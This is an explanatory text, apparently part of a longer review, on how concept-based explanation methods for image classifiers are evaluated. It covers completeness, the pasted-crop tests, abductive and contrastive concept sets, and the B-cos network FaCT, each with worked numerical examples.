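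Completeness is easy to achieve with useless concepts, for instance by calling each of the 2,048 channels a concept. A single concept can also reproduce the score for one class, such as "shovel", if its vector points along the weights for that class. But such a concept only restates the score, without explaining what in the picture led to it.

Completeness also doesn't help to choose between conflicting explanations. Banks A and B, which fitted the same two pictures exactly, are both complete, but only bank A contains a concept that counts against the class. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that one must evaluate the meaning of concepts separately. Their result is most useful for rejecting banks, since a bank with a large completeness error must be leaving out something that affects the output.

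### Predicting a class from pasted crops

If a set of concepts is enough for a class, the network should assign that class to a picture that shows only those concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer build such pictures to test this. They take 500 images that the network assigns to a class and record the activations of the last convolutional layer. They set aside positions that count against the class and multiply the activations at the remaining positions by their contribution to the class score. They then use NMF to divide the result into four concepts. The head therefore influences which concepts the method finds, whereas CRAFT uses the head only to score concepts after finding them.

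For each concept, Herdt and Otero Baguer search 11.5 million crops from the training images for the one whose activations are most similar to the concept vector. They paste the four resulting crops into one picture and run the network on it. An ordinary ResNet50 assigned the picture to the intended class for 99.6% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The network may already recognise the class in each crop, which makes this result less impressive. In the stricter version of the test, Herdt and Otero Baguer excluded every crop that the network assigned to the class when it was shown that crop alone. The network still assigned the combined picture to the intended class in 911 of 1,000 cases. In smaller tests with 100 classes, a ResNet34 and a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to pictures both reached 86%.

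For "basketball", the network labelled the four separate crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but labelled the combined picture "basketball" with a confidence of 0.96. Two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a sports hall floor, were enough for a confidence of 0.87. This is good evidence that the network can predict basketball without a ball, and it fits ACE's finding about jerseys.

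The way the final block works helps explain why the test succeeds so often. The class scores are averages over positions, so combining crops roughly averages their scores. Suppose each of four crops scores 8 for "basketball", 10 for a class of its own and 2 for the other three crops' classes. On its own, no crop would be labelled "basketball". The combined picture would be, because it scores about 8 for "basketball" and about 4 for each of the other four classes.

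The network can therefore assign the combination to the class even if the four crops don't show four different concepts that it needs together. It's enough that each crop scores fairly high for the class and that the highest-scoring other class differs from crop to crop. A crop also contains more than the concept it illustrates, and the network may be responding to the rest. Showing that the concepts matter would require comparing these pictures with combinations of crops that have equally high class scores but were picked without the concept vectors. The test also can't show that a concept is necessary, since different crops might produce the same class.

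A failure is easier to interpret. The four crops for "Alaskan malamute" gave a picture that the network labelled "Siberian husky", with a confidence of 0.42 against 0.26 for the malamute. Herdt and Otero Baguer recommend discarding the explanation when this happens. They got a better explanation by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two breeds, then using it instead of the contributions to select and weight the positions. The network labelled the picture from the new crops "Alaskan malamute", with a confidence of 0.81.

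They also ran the test on CRAFT, which did slightly worse overall, and its results fell when they used more than six concepts. They suggest that CRAFT's less important concepts represent things that are in the pictures but don't support the class. The Sobol index may contribute because it has no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can still rank high and have its crop added to the picture.

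### Keeping some concepts and erasing the rest

Removing one concept at a time can miss important concepts when any one of them is enough to preserve the prediction. Suppose "shovel" leads the next-best class by 5 points in the astronaut's photograph. "Dirt" and "ski pants" each add 3 points to that lead, "boots" adds 1, and everything else subtracts 2. Removing either "dirt" or "ski pants" leaves a lead of 2, so neither is necessary on its own. Removing both puts "shovel" 1 point behind and changes the prediction.

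Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for such sets systematically in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction when all the others are erased. In the example, "dirt" alone is enough, because 3 − 2 leaves "shovel" a point ahead, and "ski pants" alone is also enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. In the example, "dirt" and "ski pants" together form such a set. A set is minimal if none of its concepts is superfluous, so one picture can have several explanations of different sizes.

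Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 concepts have over a million subsets. Canizales and colleagues assume that adding a concept back never turns the prediction away from the original class, so they can check each set with one run of the head. They report evidence for this, but the assumption fails whenever a concept counts strongly enough against the class. If a fourth concept in the astronaut's picture contributed −2, adding it to "dirt" would turn a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1.

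The concepts come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. To represent a concept, Canizales and colleagues write captions that mention it and average CLIP's vectors for those captions. They learn linear maps between CLIP's vectors and the activations of the network they want to explain. The method requires no labelled pictures. They tested a ResNet18, a VGG19 and CLIP itself on everyday objects and satellite images, and found that a few short explanations covered a large majority of the pictures in each group. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was a sufficient explanation, which suggests that the network relied on the surroundings.

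The accuracy of these explanations depends on how well the concepts are erased. One of the three methods that Canizales and colleagues tried finds the most similar activations that are at right angles to the vectors of the erased concepts. In the two-channel example, the activations were (5, 3), with 2 units of blade and 3 of light. The nearest activations for which the decoding direction gives a blade value of zero are (4, 4), but the same picture without the blade would have (3, 3), so the method removes the blade and also adds a unit of light. For a class with weights of 1 and 1, the score would stay at 8 instead of falling to 6, which would wrongly suggest that the class doesn't depend on blades.

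The vocabulary also limits the answer. If the prediction stays the same after every listed concept is erased, the smallest sufficient set is empty, which means the network relied on something that isn't on the list or that the erasing failed to remove.

### Building the concepts into the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built the network FaCT around a sparse autoencoder. FaCT avoids the gap between real and rebuilt activations by using only the rebuilt ones, so the concepts can't leave out anything that affects the output. All classes use the same concepts, so a school bus and a car can share a "wheel" concept.

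The contributions are exact because of the B-cos layers that the network consists of. A single unit of such a layer, with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, computes

$$(w\cdot x)\,\left|\cos(w, x)\right|^{B-1}$$

where $B$ is a fixed setting. For a given picture, the cosine is just a number, which is why a class score can be divided exactly among the concepts. An early "yellow" concept, for example, accounts for 4.3% of one "school bus" score. Dividing each concept's activation among the pixels works the same way. This gives a map without the approximations that CRAFT needs, although people still have to decide what the concept is.

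Contributions that add up exactly to the output do not necessarily show what would happen if a concept were absent. With $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it from the first input. Setting the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, an increase of 1.2, even though the second input contributed nothing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' deletion tests are therefore an important addition to the formula, because they show that the concepts with the largest contributions do tend to matter most when removed.

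Parchami-Araghi and colleagues present FaCT as a new model, so its explanations apply to that model rather than to an existing network. This may not matter to someone choosing a network to use, but it matters a lot to someone who has to find out why an existing ResNet50 classified a photo of an astronaut as a shovel. FaCT might label the same photo correctly, or make the same mistake for a different reason. FaCT also differs slightly from the B-cos network without the autoencoder, because the reconstruction changes the network's activations.

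A milder form of the same objection applies to CRAFT's importance scores, because they describe the original head applied to rebuilt activations. One can measure the difference by running the head on the original and rebuilt activations and comparing the predictions. For FaCT, a similar comparison with the ResNet50 could show that the two networks give the same answers, but not that they use the same concepts to reach them.
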